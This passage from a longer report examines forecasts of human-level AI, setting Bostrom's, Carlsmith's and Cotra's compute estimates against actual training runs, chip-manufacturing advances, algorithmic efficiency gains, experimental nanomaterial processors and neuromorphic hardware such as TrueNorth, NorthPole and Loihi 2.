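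Bostrom was correct that big networks take a lot of computation to train. Cotra estimated that a model needing ten times as much computation to run would need about a hundred times as much to train, because larger models also need more examples. But the faster computers Bostrom had forecast made that training feasible. Engineers built much of what he had hoped for, a general learning device with little specialised knowledge built in, before neuroscientists could explain how the brain's version works.

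### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI fairly quickly. AI systems would help design better ones, and funding would increase because each further improvement would be worth more. Faster processors would help even if nobody improved the software. In his companion paper, he calculated that if speed doubled every two years, machines could think more than a hundred times as fast as humans within fourteen years (seven doublings give a factor of 128).

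He called such a machine "weak superintelligence", since it would have roughly human abilities but use them faster. "Strong" superintelligence would require better thinking, and his argument for it relied on AI systems improving their successors. He conceded that this might have diminishing returns once researchers had made the easy improvements, and that there was no clear way to predict whether it would.

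The calculation about speed relies on Moore's law continuing after human-level AI arrives, but Bostrom himself had said that nobody could use the law to argue about dates much beyond 2012. His point about copying what one system has learned does not depend on hardware trends, and companies now do this routinely when they run many copies of a trained model.

### How later researchers estimated the brain

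In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom gave much larger estimates of the computing power needed to model a human brain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reproduces three of them. A network of simple spiking neurons would require 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a model of the electrical behaviour inside neurons 10²², and a model that included the cell's metabolism 10²⁵. They thought supercomputers could reach these speeds in 2019, 2033 and 2044 at the earliest. The supercomputer Fugaku was still short of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2020, so the 2019 date was slightly too early.

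Those are requirements for emulation. Carlsmith asked the less demanding question of how much computing power would be enough to do any cognitive task that a human brain can. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods, giving most weight to one that resembles Bostrom's count of signals.

Carlsmith found estimates of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second for each neuron most plausible, whereas Bostrom had assumed 100. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals would arrive at synapses each second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal, which gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought this range would probably also cover learning and the processes that determine when neurons spike. The top of the range matches Bostrom's figure partly by luck, since Bostrom had assumed far more signals but much less computation for each.

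Carlsmith also tried a modern version of Moravec's method. An image-recognition network that uses 10⁹ FLOP per picture would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process ten pictures a second. To scale this up to the brain, Carlsmith had to guess how much of the visual cortex does comparable work and how far the network falls short of human vision. His guesses, which he called "very made-up", gave totals from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

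He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%. His range doesn't establish the minimum. He compared the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out how many a new one needs. That many would be enough, but a better design might use far fewer.

### From running a mind to training one

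If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to run a human-level mind, then ten of the $10,000 chips Carlsmith mentioned were fast enough in 2020. But nobody had the software to turn them into a human-level AI. In machine learning, that software comes from long and expensive training. Moravec foresaw something like this in 1998, when he imagined factory supercomputers a thousand times more powerful than a robot's own processor working through large sets of examples and then copying the results into every robot.

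Cotra therefore asked how much computation it would take to train AI powerful enough to raise the world's economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Her simplest comparison was with a human upbringing. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gets through

10¹⁵ × 9.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

between birth and the age of thirty. Fugaku could do that much arithmetic in about a month.

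Cotra did not think this would be enough. GPT-3 had learned from about 300 billion pieces of text, which she estimated would take a person around 100 lifetimes to read. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft, had practised for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Evolution may also have given babies useful expectations about faces, objects and language from the start. And training AlphaStar had already taken about 10²³ FLOP, so if 10²⁴ were enough, some rich company would probably have already spent the money to discover this. She therefore multiplied the lifetime figure by about a thousand, to 10²⁷ FLOP, and still gave this line of reasoning a weight of only 5%.

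She put more trust in trends from existing neural networks, using the formula

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*ᵅ

*F* is the computation the model does in the time a person would experience as one second, and *H* is how many such seconds of experience it takes to learn from one example. *P* is the number of adjustable parameters, mostly weights, and *KP*ᵅ is the number of examples a model of that size needs, with *K* and *α* estimated from theory and experiments. She assumed the model would run at about ten times the brain's speed. Training would need around 10³¹ FLOP if an example took about a second, and closer to 10³⁸ if the model had to act for years before getting feedback on its performance. As an extreme case, she estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history had performed 10⁴¹ FLOP.

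Training runs have since gone well past a human lifetime's computation. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or some 20 lifetimes, to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Its estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶, or 500 lifetimes. Even if the brain runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, Grok 4 took more computation than a brain performs in thirty years. Both models learned from far more data than a person does, yet neither could do everything a human mind can, so a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods their makers had.

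But Grok 4's training compute was also within a factor of two of Cotra's adjusted lifetime figure, 10²⁷ FLOP. If training runs of about that size produce human-level AI, the lifetime comparison, to which she gave very little weight, will have been her best guide. Many forecasters already think her overall estimate, which centred on the 2050s, was too cautious. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) describes that date as no longer plausible. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her premises were impressively accurate but her conclusion was "twenty years too late". That verdict compares her forecast with newer ones, so it could also be wrong.

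Neuroscience has a much smaller role in Cotra's method than in Bostrom's, because he needed it to explain how to build the machine. Cotra used it mainly to estimate how much computation training would take, and her estimates differ by many powers of ten depending on whether training is compared with a human lifetime, with evolution or with other neural networks.

### What AI experts expected to help

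Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked 549 people which research approaches might contribute most to AI that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The 170 who responded were people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at two conferences on general AI, members of the Greek AI association, and people on a list of the 100 most-cited living AI researchers. They could choose as many of the 17 options as they liked.

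| Approach | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Architectures that combine several mental abilities | 42.0% |
| Algorithms that computational neuroscientists find in the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Systems with a body | 34.9% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
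| Artificial evolution | 29.0% |
| Other methods that some researcher already knows | 23.7% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% |
| None, now or later | 17.8% |
| Swarm intelligence | 13.6% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |
| Bayesian networks | 2.6% |

Neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets produced the language models of the following decade, but each was chosen by fewer than 40% of respondents. Slightly more expected computational neuroscience to help. Nanotechnology was not one of the options, except as a contributor to faster hardware.

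These percentages warrant some caution. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited researchers replied, and only about a tenth of the Greek association's members. Most responses came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom helped to organise or host. Müller and Bostrom described the list of options as an eclectic mix, which they included partly to make people think before giving dates.

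They found only one significant difference between the groups, which was over whole brain emulation. It was chosen by 46% of the people from the conferences on general AI and by none of the most-cited researchers. Hardly any respondents came from the field that would have to supply the brain data. The results page from PT-AI, the philosophy conference, shows that 107 of the 170 respondents worked mainly in computer science and only three in biology, physiology or neuroscience.

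## Nanometre-scale chips and the growth of AI computing

Computer chips are the best evidence that nanotechnology, in the broad sense, has driven AI progress. They have had parts smaller than 100 nanometres since the early 2000s. Mark Liu and H.-S. Philip Wong argued in *How We'll Reach a 1 Trillion Transistor GPU* that the major AI milestones of the past three decades "would have been impossible" without the most advanced chips of their time. Liu was then chairman of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and Wong was its chief scientist.

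They matched each milestone to a generation of chip manufacturing, which the industry labels by size. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 with chips from the 600- and 350-nanometre generations. The Toronto network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest ran on 40-nanometre chips, and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo ran on 28-nanometre chips. They also wrote that OpenAI trained the first ChatGPT on 5-nanometre chips, which is doubtful because Nvidia's main training chip at the time was a 7-nanometre one.

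William Dally, chief scientist of the chip designer Nvidia, gave a more persuasive version of the argument in his talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). He pointed out that the algorithms in the Toronto network dated from the 1980s and that large collections of images were available by 2009, but researchers still lacked a computer that could train a big enough network in a reasonable time. Two Nvidia graphics chips then trained one in about two weeks.

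TSMC and Nvidia both profit from this account, but the dates support it. If the methods were decades old and the data were ready, AI would probably have advanced more slowly without the hardware. This is an argument for faster computers, and it applies to nanotechnology only to the extent that smaller transistors made them faster.

### How chipmakers got past 2007

Bostrom expected the silicon technology of 1998 to reach its physical limit in about 2007. The limit comes from the way a transistor works. A transistor is a switch in which a voltage on the gate lets current flow through a strip of silicon called the channel. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026) explains that smaller transistors need less energy and less space on the chip for each bit, so designers can fit in more processing power.

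In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rules for shrinking a transistor's dimensions and lowering its voltage together, which made chips faster without making them hotter. Engineers used this method until the mid-2000s, when it stopped working because they could not lower the voltage much further and current leaked through transistors that were supposed to be off. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), leakage rose from about 0.01% of switching power in the one-micrometre generation to about 10% in the 100-nanometre generation. Under industry forecasts from the early 2000s, leakage would exceed switching power by the end of the decade.

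Five changes carried silicon further:

- **Strained silicon.** From 2003, Intel slightly stretched or squeezed the silicon crystal in the channel, which lets electric charge move through it faster.
- **New gate insulators.** The insulating layer of silicon dioxide had become about 1.2 nanometres thick, or roughly five atoms, and electrons were tunnelling through it. In 2007 Intel replaced it with a hafnium compound, which has the same electrical effect in a thicker layer.
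- **Fin-shaped transistors.** Intel began selling chips in 2012 whose channels stand up from the surface like fins, with the gate wrapped around three sides. The gate can then shut off the current more completely. Ho and colleagues report that this design reduced leakage by orders of magnitude.
- **Extreme-ultraviolet lithography.** Chipmakers print circuit patterns with light, and shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. Around 2019 they began replacing some 193-nanometre light with 13.5-nanometre light, which they produce by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin.
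- **Nanosheet transistors.** Samsung introduced these in 2022 and TSMC in 2025. The channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and, as Jacobs, in *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production*, explains, the gate completely encloses them, which reduces leakage again.

Bostrom had suggested extreme-ultraviolet light, larger wafers and chips with more layers as possible ways past the limit. The industry adopted all three, and the memory beside an AI processor is now a stack of vertically connected chips. He also suggested gallium arsenide, a different semiconductor, but it did not displace silicon in processors. He mentioned molecular nanotechnology only in a note about the longer term, and none of the five changes required it.

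### What a 2-nanometre label means

The "2-nanometre" label names a manufacturing generation, and the main dimensions of such a chip are much larger. Ho and colleagues give the distance from one gate to the next in a "3-nanometre" process as 48 nanometres, and the industry roadmap they cite projected that it would shrink only to 38 nanometres by 2037. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, an average of about 10,000 square nanometres per transistor, or a square 100 nanometres on a side. Some transistor parts are far smaller, such as the sheets in a nanosheet transistor, which are several nanometres thick.

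Dally called the nanometre labels on chips "a little bit made up". Going from 28 to 4 nanometres should shrink everything sevenfold, but the spacing of the metal wires, the measurement he thinks matters most, shrank slightly less than threefold.

The labels are more useful for comparing one company's successive generations. Jacobs reports that TSMC's 2-nanometre process should run 10% to 15% faster than an earlier 3-nanometre one at the same power, or use 25% to 30% less power at the same speed. It also fits in up to 20% more transistors. These improvements are solid but much smaller than the change from "3" to "2" implies.

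TSMC started volume production of 2-nanometre chips in the last quarter of 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC officially begins 2nm chip volume production in Q4 2025* (2025). Market Business News reported in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* that the process brought in 8% of the company's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 3% the quarter before. The 3-, 5- and 7-nanometre generations together brought in 71%. Intel and Samsung have competing processes, but Liang reported in *Intel and Samsung advance 2nm GAA* that they produced too few working chips to challenge TSMC as a supplier to other companies.

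Comptoir Hardware's *TSMC muscle encore sa production de puces en 2 nm* (2026) lists a MediaTek phone processor and AMD's next server processors as the first 2-nanometre products. Nvidia's Blackwell is a 4-nanometre chip. 2-nanometre chips have therefore contributed little, if anything, to the AI models companies have trained so far.

### Where the growth in training compute came from

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six. Developers can increase training compute by using faster chips, using more chips, or running them for longer. In an analysis of large training runs since 2018, Epoch AI found that chip speed grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69, and the length of runs by 1.53.

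Multiplying these together gives growth of about 3.6 times a year. The direct estimate for the same period is 4.2 times a year. Epoch AI attributes the gap to models for which it lacks one or more of the three figures. The fivefold estimate covers a later period and includes only language models.

Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, for 30 days. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of their maximum speed. If everything then grows at Epoch AI's rates for four years, the result looks like this:

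| | First run | Four years later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 4.0 times |
| Number of chips | 1,000 | 8,200 | 8.2 times |
| Length of run | 30 days | 164 days | 5.5 times |
| Training compute | 10²³ FLOP | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 177 times |

The second run is about the size of GPT-4's. Because the factors multiply, each one's fair share of the credit is proportional to its logarithm. Faster chips then account for 27% of the growth, longer runs for 33%, and more chips for 41%. If chips had not improved, the company could have reached the same total by buying four times as many, or by letting the other two factors keep growing for about another year and a half. Liu and Wong's word "impossible" is therefore too strong, at least over so short a period.

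The number of chips depends mostly on money. Bostrom noted that a computer twice as fast as the best of 1997 cost $94 million, and concluded that even massive extra funding would buy only a modest increase in computing power in the short term. He recognized that engineers could divide brain-like computation among many moderately fast processors, but did not foresee how much companies would eventually pay for them. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Manufacturing still matters, because the same money buys more computing when each chip does more.

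Epoch AI argues that a training run of more than about nine months is uneconomic and expects leading models to reach that length by around 2027. Developers could then no longer add computing power by lengthening runs, and would need to buy chips even faster to maintain the same growth.

### Shorter numbers and better designs

Some of the increase in chip speed comes from using less precise numbers, not from smaller transistors. Computers once trained neural networks with 32-bit numbers, but the networks can work with much less precision. Dally explained that a multiplication with half as many bits uses about a quarter of the energy, because the circuit combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other.

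Epoch AI does not estimate separately how much lower precision contributed to the growth since 2018, but the contribution was probably small. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman found that chips got 36% faster each year at a constant 16-bit precision. At that rate, they would become 3.4 times faster in four years, which would account for most of the fourfold gain in the example. The comparison is rough because the two datasets cover different chips.

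Over a longer period, lower precision has mattered more than anything else in chip design. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, compared an Nvidia chip from 2012 with a Blackwell chip from 2024 that runs trained networks about 5,000 times faster. He divided the gain as follows, and the last column gives each cause's share by logarithms:

| Cause | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 times | 41% |
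| Instructions that do more arithmetic at once | 12.5 times | 30% |
| Better manufacturing processes | 3 times | 13% |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 times | 8% |
| Two large pieces of silicon joined as one chip | 2 times | 8% |

The second row needs some explanation. Before a chip can do arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers. By Dally's figures, that takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while one multiplication and addition takes 1.5, so nearly all the energy goes on preparation. Nvidia's later chips have a single instruction that multiplies two small matrices, which involves 128 arithmetic operations. The arithmetic then takes 110 picojoules, while the preparation still takes 30, or about a fifth of the total.

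Dally's measure understates manufacturing's share because it counts only energy efficiency, and smaller transistors also leave room for more circuits. The 2012 chip had about 7 billion transistors, while the H100 has 80 billion on a piece of silicon less than one and a half times as large. Nvidia's designers could not have added so many matrix units without smaller transistors.

The other is that 4-bit numbers are so far mainly useful for running models, not training them. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) expects 8-bit training to become standard by about 2028 and says training is still unstable at 4 bits. With the 16-bit numbers that most developers have used for training, the H100 is only about 250 times as fast as the 2012 chip was with 32-bit numbers. On a logarithmic scale, a threefold gain makes up about a fifth of a 250-fold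 increase, a larger share than it does of a 5,000-fold increase.

### The separate contribution of algorithms

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less computation, which adds to the gains from growth in training compute. Ho, Erdil, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012. This is like multiplying a company's computing power by about 2.8 every year.

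If training compute also grows fivefold a year, algorithms and compute together produce a gain of about 14 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contribute about 39% of that gain and training compute 61%. Faster chips account for 27% of the growth in compute, or about a sixth of the total gain, and smaller transistors account for only part of that sixth.

These shares are not very precise, because the halving time could plausibly have been anywhere from five to fourteen months. Algorithmic progress also depends on hardware. Google researchers designed the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, partly so that it could process a whole sequence in parallel, which suits graphics chips. Some algorithmic improvements also save much more computation in large training runs than in small ones. Slower chips would therefore probably have slowed progress in algorithms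 too.

### Whether chips count as nanotechnology

Forecasters in the 1980s who expected nanotechnology to bring about AI meant molecular manufacturing, not silicon chips, which Drexler classed as bulk technology. His classification still fits, because chipmakers print patterns on a wafer and etch away unwanted material without choosing where individual atoms go. They do build up some insulating films one atomic layer at a time, but this controls only the film's thickness.

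In Eth's map of the technologies that lead to human-level AI, computing hardware is the only one that all three routes directly require. He places nanotechnology research "further upstream", as a major source of better hardware.

Eth is right that AI depends on nanotechnology. The hafnium insulator and the nanosheet transistor came from research on how materials behave at the scale of nanometres, and AI companies rely on the results. But his map has no quantities, so it cannot be used to estimate how much faster AI advanced because of this research. The measurements above suggest that the research contributed a real but minority share of AI's progress. The reply also does not support Drexler's forecast, since none of the chips came from a machine that positions molecules. Eth thought nanotechnology would matter most as silicon approached its limits and other materials had to replace it, which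 has not happened yet.

### Processors made from other materials

Eth's example of a successor to silicon was the carbon nanotube, a rolled-up sheet of carbon atoms about a nanometre wide that carries current very efficiently. In 2013 a Stanford group that included Wong, who later became TSMC's chief scientist, built a simple computer with 178 nanotube transistors. In 2019 an MIT group led by Max Shulaker, who had worked on the Stanford computer as a student, reported a 16-bit processor with more than 14,000 nanotube transistors.

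Some nanotubes conduct like a metal, so a transistor made from them never switches off properly. Engineers had thought they would need nanotubes that were 99.999999% pure. The MIT group designed its circuits to work with 99.99% purity, which suppliers could already provide. In 2024 researchers at Peking University described a 3,000-transistor nanotube chip designed for neural networks.

Other groups use two-dimensional materials, which are sheets one or a few atoms thick. A gate can control the current in such a thin channel very well. In 2017, researchers in Vienna built a molybdenum disulphide processor that had 115 transistors and worked on one bit at a time. In 2025, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a 32-bit processor with 5,900 transistors, using the same material. That year, a team at Pennsylvania State University built a simple computer with about 2,000 transistors from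 two such materials. It ran at up to 25,000 cycles a second.

The H100 runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second and has nearly six million times as many transistors as the MIT processor. These experiments show that people can build working computers from new nanomaterials, which no one has done with rod logic. AI companies have not used any of them, and Dally does not think alternatives to silicon are competitive yet.

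### How much further silicon can improve

AI developers would need a replacement sooner if silicon were close to its limits. Ho and colleagues estimated how much more arithmetic ordinary chips could eventually do with each joule of energy. They counted the energy needed to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them:

energy per operation = *N* × (*Q* + *CLV*²)

*N* is the number of transistors that switch during one operation, and *Q* is the energy each one uses. *C* is the capacitance of a metre of wire (the charge it stores per volt), *L* is the length of wire for each transistor, and *V* is the voltage. The starting value for *Q* was about ten times the Landauer limit, because a transistor also has to hold its state reliably.

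They gave each quantity a wide range. In the middle of those ranges, 300 transistors switch for each 4-bit operation, and each uses about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Charging each transistor's wire uses about the same amount of energy, so better transistors alone would at most double the efficiency from that point. After sampling many combinations of values, they estimated a typical limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule.

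The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, but with 16-bit numbers. Allowing for the difference in precision, Ho and colleagues found that ordinary chips could become about 200 times more efficient, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times. Energy efficiency has recently doubled about every 2.7 years, so at that pace a 200-fold improvement would take roughly two decades. Dally forecasts a smaller gain, another tenfold from better hardware design.

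Even the low end of that range would give AI companies years of further gains without molecular manufacturing or nanotubes. Electricity is also a small part of the cost. Ho and colleagues calculated that the power to run an H100 for five years would cost about $3,000, while the chip itself cost $30,000 in 2023. As chips get cheaper, power will become a larger share of the cost, and the efficiency limit will then determine how much computing a company can afford.

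The estimate leaves out engineered nanomaterials, such as carbon-nanotube wires, and reversible computing, the energy-saving principle behind rod logic. Either could raise the limit, though engineers would have to redesign the chips.

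## Chips modelled on neurons

Some engineers have tried to make computing more efficient with neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate the brain's neurons and synapses. Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, started the field in the 1980s. Nanotechnology and neuroscience overlap most in this field, because brain research suggested the chips' layout and some designers hoped to build them from new nanoscale parts.

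### How they differ from graphics chips

A graphics chip keeps most of a neural network's weights in separate memory chips and fetches them as needed. Moving a number between chips takes much more energy than multiplying it. A neuromorphic chip divides its memory among many small cores, so each weight is stored beside the circuit that uses it.

Most of these chips also do work only when a spike arrives. A common design is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which updates its charge *V* at each time step:

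*V(t+1) = λV(t) + Σ wᵢsᵢ(t)*

Here *λ* is slightly less than 1, so the charge leaks away, and *wᵢ* is the strength of synapse *i*. The input *sᵢ* is 1 if a spike has arrived at that synapse and 0 if not. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron sends out its own spike and *V* drops back to zero.

Suppose 1,000 neurons each receive signals from the same 1,000 inputs, and 2% of the inputs spike. A graphics chip that treats this as ordinary matrix arithmetic does a million multiplications. A neuromorphic chip skips the inactive inputs and does 20,000 additions. If every input spikes, it can't skip any and does a million additions.

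Some neuromorphic chips can also learn as they run. They can use local learning rules, which depend only on what happens at the synapse, whereas backpropagation needs an error signal from the network's output. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse gets stronger if its input spike arrives just before the receiving neuron fires, and weaker if the spike arrives just after. Intel's Loihi chips can apply rules like this, while IBM's chips run networks already trained elsewhere.

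### Memristors

A memristor is a resistor whose resistance depends on how much charge has passed through it, according to Scientific American's *Missing Link of Electronics Discovered*. Leon Chua, an electrical engineer, predicted the memristor in 1971, and Stanley Williams's group at Hewlett-Packard announced a working one in 2008. The prototype was a film of titanium dioxide five nanometres thick between platinum electrodes, according to Chemistry World's *Titanium oxide film ends four-decade quest for basic circuit component*.

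One layer of the film conducts well because it lacks some oxygen atoms, and the other conducts badly. Current pushes the boundary between them one way or the other, and the boundary stays there when the current stops. If the film has thickness *D* and the conducting layer has thickness *w*, the total resistance is

*R = R*ₒₙ(*w/D*) + *R*ₒ𝒻𝒻(1 − *w/D*)

where *R*ₒₙ and *R*ₒ𝒻𝒻 are the resistances of a fully conducting and a fully non-conducting film. In the Hewlett-Packard model, the effect grows with the inverse square of the thickness, so it is a million times stronger in a film a thousand times thinner. The memristor therefore depends on nanotechnology more directly than most brain-like hardware does.

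It can act as a synapse, with its conductance (the inverse of resistance) as the weight. *The Role of Phase-Change Memory in Edge Computing and Analog In-Memory Computing* describes how a grid of such devices multiplies a vector by a matrix:

1. A device at each crossing of a row wire and a column wire stores one number of the matrix as a conductance *Gᵢⱼ*.
2. The circuit applies the numbers of the vector to the rows as voltages *Vᵢ*.
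3. By Ohm's law, each device passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance.
4. The currents in each column add up, so the column's total is *Iⱼ = Σ GᵢⱼVᵢ*.

If two rows carry 0.1 and 0.2 volts, and the devices in one column have conductances of 3 and 1 microsiemens, the column carries 0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5 microamps. Every column does this at the same time, so a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 devices performs a million multiplications in one step, without moving any weights.

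The difficulty with memristor grids is accuracy. *Resistive switching memristors* describes "sneak paths", where current leaks through neighbouring devices. Voltage also drops along the wires, a drop that *A Fully-Integrated Memristor Chip for Edge Learning* tries to reduce by changing how the devices are connected. Both problems get worse in larger grids.

Memristor chips work on narrow tasks. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Analog neural network–based wireless receiver*, used one to decode simulated radio signals. Their networks identified with 99.55% accuracy which of seven encoding schemes a signal used, and the receiver recovered a 98,304-bit image with about one bit wrong. They had trained the networks on other hardware, and the networks were tiny compared with a language model.

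### DARPA's SyNAPSE programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began the SyNAPSE programme in 2008. In its call for proposals, reproduced in *SyNAPSE* (Modha, 2008), DARPA estimated that existing machines were a million to a billion times less efficient than biological systems in complex, real-world environments. It wanted electronics that could scale up to the size of a brain and learn from their surroundings without a programmer supplying the algorithm.

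The first phase was about nanoscale synapses. HRL Laboratories, a research company owned by Boeing and General Motors, developed a device so small that 10 billion would fit on a square centimetre. The company's *HRL Researchers to Build Brain-Like Microcircuitry* (2009) reports that the device survived more than 100 million cycles and could last five to seven years at ten operations a second. These figures are hard to reconcile, since 100 million cycles at that rate take only about four months. To last five to seven years, the device would need to survive far more cycles or change on only about one operation in twenty.

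IBM's team, under the computer scientist Dharmendra Modha, also planned to start with nanoscale synapses. But TrueNorth, the chip it presented in 2014, used 5.4 billion ordinary transistors instead, which Samsung manufactured with its 28-nanometre process. The chip had 4,096 cores with 256 neurons each, for a total of about a million neurons and 256 million synapses.

IEEE Spectrum's *How IBM Got Brainlike Efficiency From the TrueNorth Chip* explains why IBM used only digital circuits. Analogue circuits are sensitive to temperature and small manufacturing differences, and chipmakers usually had to build them with processes more than a decade old. A digital chip would also behave exactly like its software simulator, so programmers could write applications before the chip existed. By then the programme had committed more than $100 million. SyNAPSE's plan to build a brain from new nanoscale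 components was closest to the old forecast, but TrueNorth, the programme's best-known product, did not use them.

TrueNorth used only about 70 milliwatts and could tell pedestrians, cyclists, cars and trucks apart in real time. DARPA's *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014) reports a hundredfold energy saving on pattern recognition, but does not name the computers it was compared with.

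Modha reported that TrueNorth performed 46 billion synaptic operations a second per watt. Carlsmith estimates that the brain handles 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic signals a second, which at 20 watts is 5 × 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹³ per watt. By this measure the brain is only about 10 to 1,000 times as efficient as TrueNorth, although TrueNorth's synapses were much simpler than real ones.

### Hala Point and NorthPole

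Intel released its second neuromorphic chip, Loihi 2, in 2021. In 2024 it delivered a machine called Hala Point to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. Hala Point holds 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a cabinet about the size of a microwave oven. Intel says the machine has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and uses at most 2,600 watts.

Intel compared the number of neurons in Hala Point to the number in an owl's brain, according to Data Center Dynamics. The comparison is generous, because Hala Point has only about 110 synapses per neuron, while neurons in real brains typically have thousands. Intel also claimed up to 15 trillion 8-bit operations a second per watt, but a chip can do arithmetic at a high rate without being fast at a useful task.

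IBM's NorthPole chip, presented in 2023, keeps memory beside the computing circuits, as TrueNorth did, but has no spiking neurons. It runs ordinary neural networks with 8-, 4- or 2-bit numbers. IBM reported in *Science* that NorthPole classified 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics chip. The comparison was fairly even, because both chips ran the same network and came from the same 12-nanometre generation. The result suggests that much of the benefit of brain-like hardware comes from keeping memory close to the computing circuits and does not require spikes.

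*A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a rack of 288 NorthPole cards that runs language models. The rack can run three copies of an IBM model with 8 billion parameters, each serving 28 people at once. Each person gets a new token (a word or piece of a word) every 2.8 milliseconds. One copy uses 84 cards and 10 kilowatts and produces about 10,300 tokens a second, or roughly one joule per token. Less than half of that power goes to the NorthPole cards, and most of the rest goes to the conventional servers that hold them.

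NorthPole is fast because the whole model stays in the chips' own memory, but each chip has only 224 megabytes. Matching the 288 gigabytes of the largest graphics chip of 2025 would take almost 1,300 NorthPole chips. OpenAI's open model with 120 billion parameters would need 440 NorthPole cards in two racks. Longer conversations also take up memory, so doubling their maximum length halves the number of users. DeBole and colleagues did not run the 8-billion-parameter model on graphics chips for comparison. They did need eight of Nvidia's H100 graphics chips for up to two weeks to adapt the model to NorthPole's lower-precision numbers.

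### A language model on Loihi 2

Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*. They used a language model with 370 million parameters and no matrix multiplication. Nearly all its weights are −1, 0 or 1 times a common factor, so the chip can add, subtract or skip each input. The model also keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of repeatedly looking back over earlier text as a transformer does, which suits a chip whose neurons keep their own state. The researchers put each of the model's 24 blocks on a separate Loihi 2 chip.

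They ran the same model and a transformer of the same size on an H100. They also tested small transformers on a Jetson Orin Nano, a 15-watt Nvidia computer for robots and other devices. Reading a prompt is much faster than writing an answer because the hardware can process many of the prompt's tokens at once. The last two columns give speed and energy per token for reading.

| Model and hardware | Writing speed | Energy per token written | Reading 500 tokens | Reading 16,000 tokens |
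|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication-free model, Loihi 2 | 41.5 tokens/s | 0.41 J | 6,632/s, 3.7 mJ | 6,632/s, 3.7 mJ |
| Same model, H100 | 13.4 tokens/s | 10.1 J | 11,400/s, 6.1 mJ | 84,600/s, 0.9 mJ |
| Transformer of the same size, H100 | 22.4 tokens/s | 5.5 J | 21,600/s, 11.3 mJ | 60,500/s, 3.8 mJ |
| Qwen2 with 500 million parameters, Jetson | 13.4 tokens/s | 0.79 J | 627/s, 17.9 mJ | 3,617/s, 5.3 mJ |

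When generating text for one user, Loihi 2 was three times as fast as the H100 running the same model and used about a twenty-fifth of the energy. Compared with the Jetson, it was three times as fast and used half the energy. The H100 processed prompts faster than Loihi 2 at every length, and with the same model it also used less energy for prompts of 4,000 tokens or more.

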